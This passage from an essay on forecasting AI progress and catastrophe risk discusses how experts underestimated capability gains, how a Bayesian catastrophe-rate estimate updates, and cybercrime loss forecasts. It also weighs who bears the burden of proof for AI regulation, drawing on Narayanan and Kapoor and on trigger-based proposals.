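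Other forecasters have mostly underestimated progress too. In January a METR forecaster guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and a month later raised the guess to over 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026). The main exception is the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, and they later revised that figure to about 75%.

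Todd's explanation of his mistake fits the updating formula. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is the expected value at q = 0.5. This was reasonable but almost certain to be wrong, because progress would follow one trend or the other. An expected catastrophe rate of 0.011 is also a reasonable midpoint that would be wrong, since the real rate would be either 0.002 or 0.02. Todd found out which trend was right in little more than a year, but if k is 10, five years without a catastrophe would only lower q from 50% to about 48%.

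No comparable scoring of forecasts about AI harm seems to exist. The nearest evidence is from the 2025 laboratory trial, where experts and superforecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed, the opposite of the error in Todd's evidence. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People underestimated test scores by a lot and AI companies' revenue by less. This pattern supports the sceptics' view, although GDP is a poor proxy for rare disasters.

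An error about capability should still change forecasts of harm, but only by a limited amount. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only two possibilities. The expert panel's overall forecast of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 then implies about a 38% chance of rapid progress. Doubling that chance to 75% raises the forecast to 8%, and certainty of rapid progress raises it to 10%. A much higher figure would require the experts to have underestimated how dangerous rapid progress would be, and Todd's scoring contains no evidence on that.

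Cybercrime will provide an early test. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 in the slow scenario, and $31 billion and $70 billion in the rapid one. Even in the rapid scenario, forecast losses grow by about 22% a year, slower than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that earlier trend continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have done better by extending the trend.

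One year's figure won't settle much, though. The Binance thieves took $6.3 billion, and a single theft of that size would cover the whole difference between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2026 if it entered the FBI's total.

### Who has to prove their number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI, because a democratic government should not limit people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They also compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. The formula can be abused in the same way, because anyone can win the argument by choosing a large enough k.

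The harm series can't provide proof of a higher rate in time to act on it. If k is 10, a catastrophe would occur every 50 years on average, and the first would kill at least 800 million people. For catastrophes of this size, requiring a visible rise in the rate before anyone may act amounts to deciding not to act.

Some proposals would replace proof of harm with an agreed trigger. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) proposes letting AI forecasters read the code and research notes of every leading developer, and regulating when their forecasts of specific disasters exceed a threshold. This would bring in information that outsiders lack. But a forecaster that never gives a probability below 1% would always set off a 1% trigger, and its track record would not show the fault.

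*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use forecasts to prepare for several scenarios instead of planning around one number. It suggests that planners revise their assumptions when they observe something definite, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials can check such a trigger more easily than a forecast of disaster, but it measures capability, so anyone who used it to justify restrictions would still need a reason to think that harm follows.

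How much proof a measure needs should depend on how much harm it would do if q turned out to be zero. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably worthwhile even at the old rate, because dangerous people and careless laboratories exist without AI, so legislators can require it without agreeing on q or k. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind, which help even if the AI risk is negligible. Advocates of a long halt to AI development do have to defend their q, because a halt would delay medicines and other benefits. With k = 10, it could prevent an expected 1.4 million deaths a year if q = 0.1, but only about 14,000 if q = 0.001.

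The same is true of its opponents if they do more than express doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.
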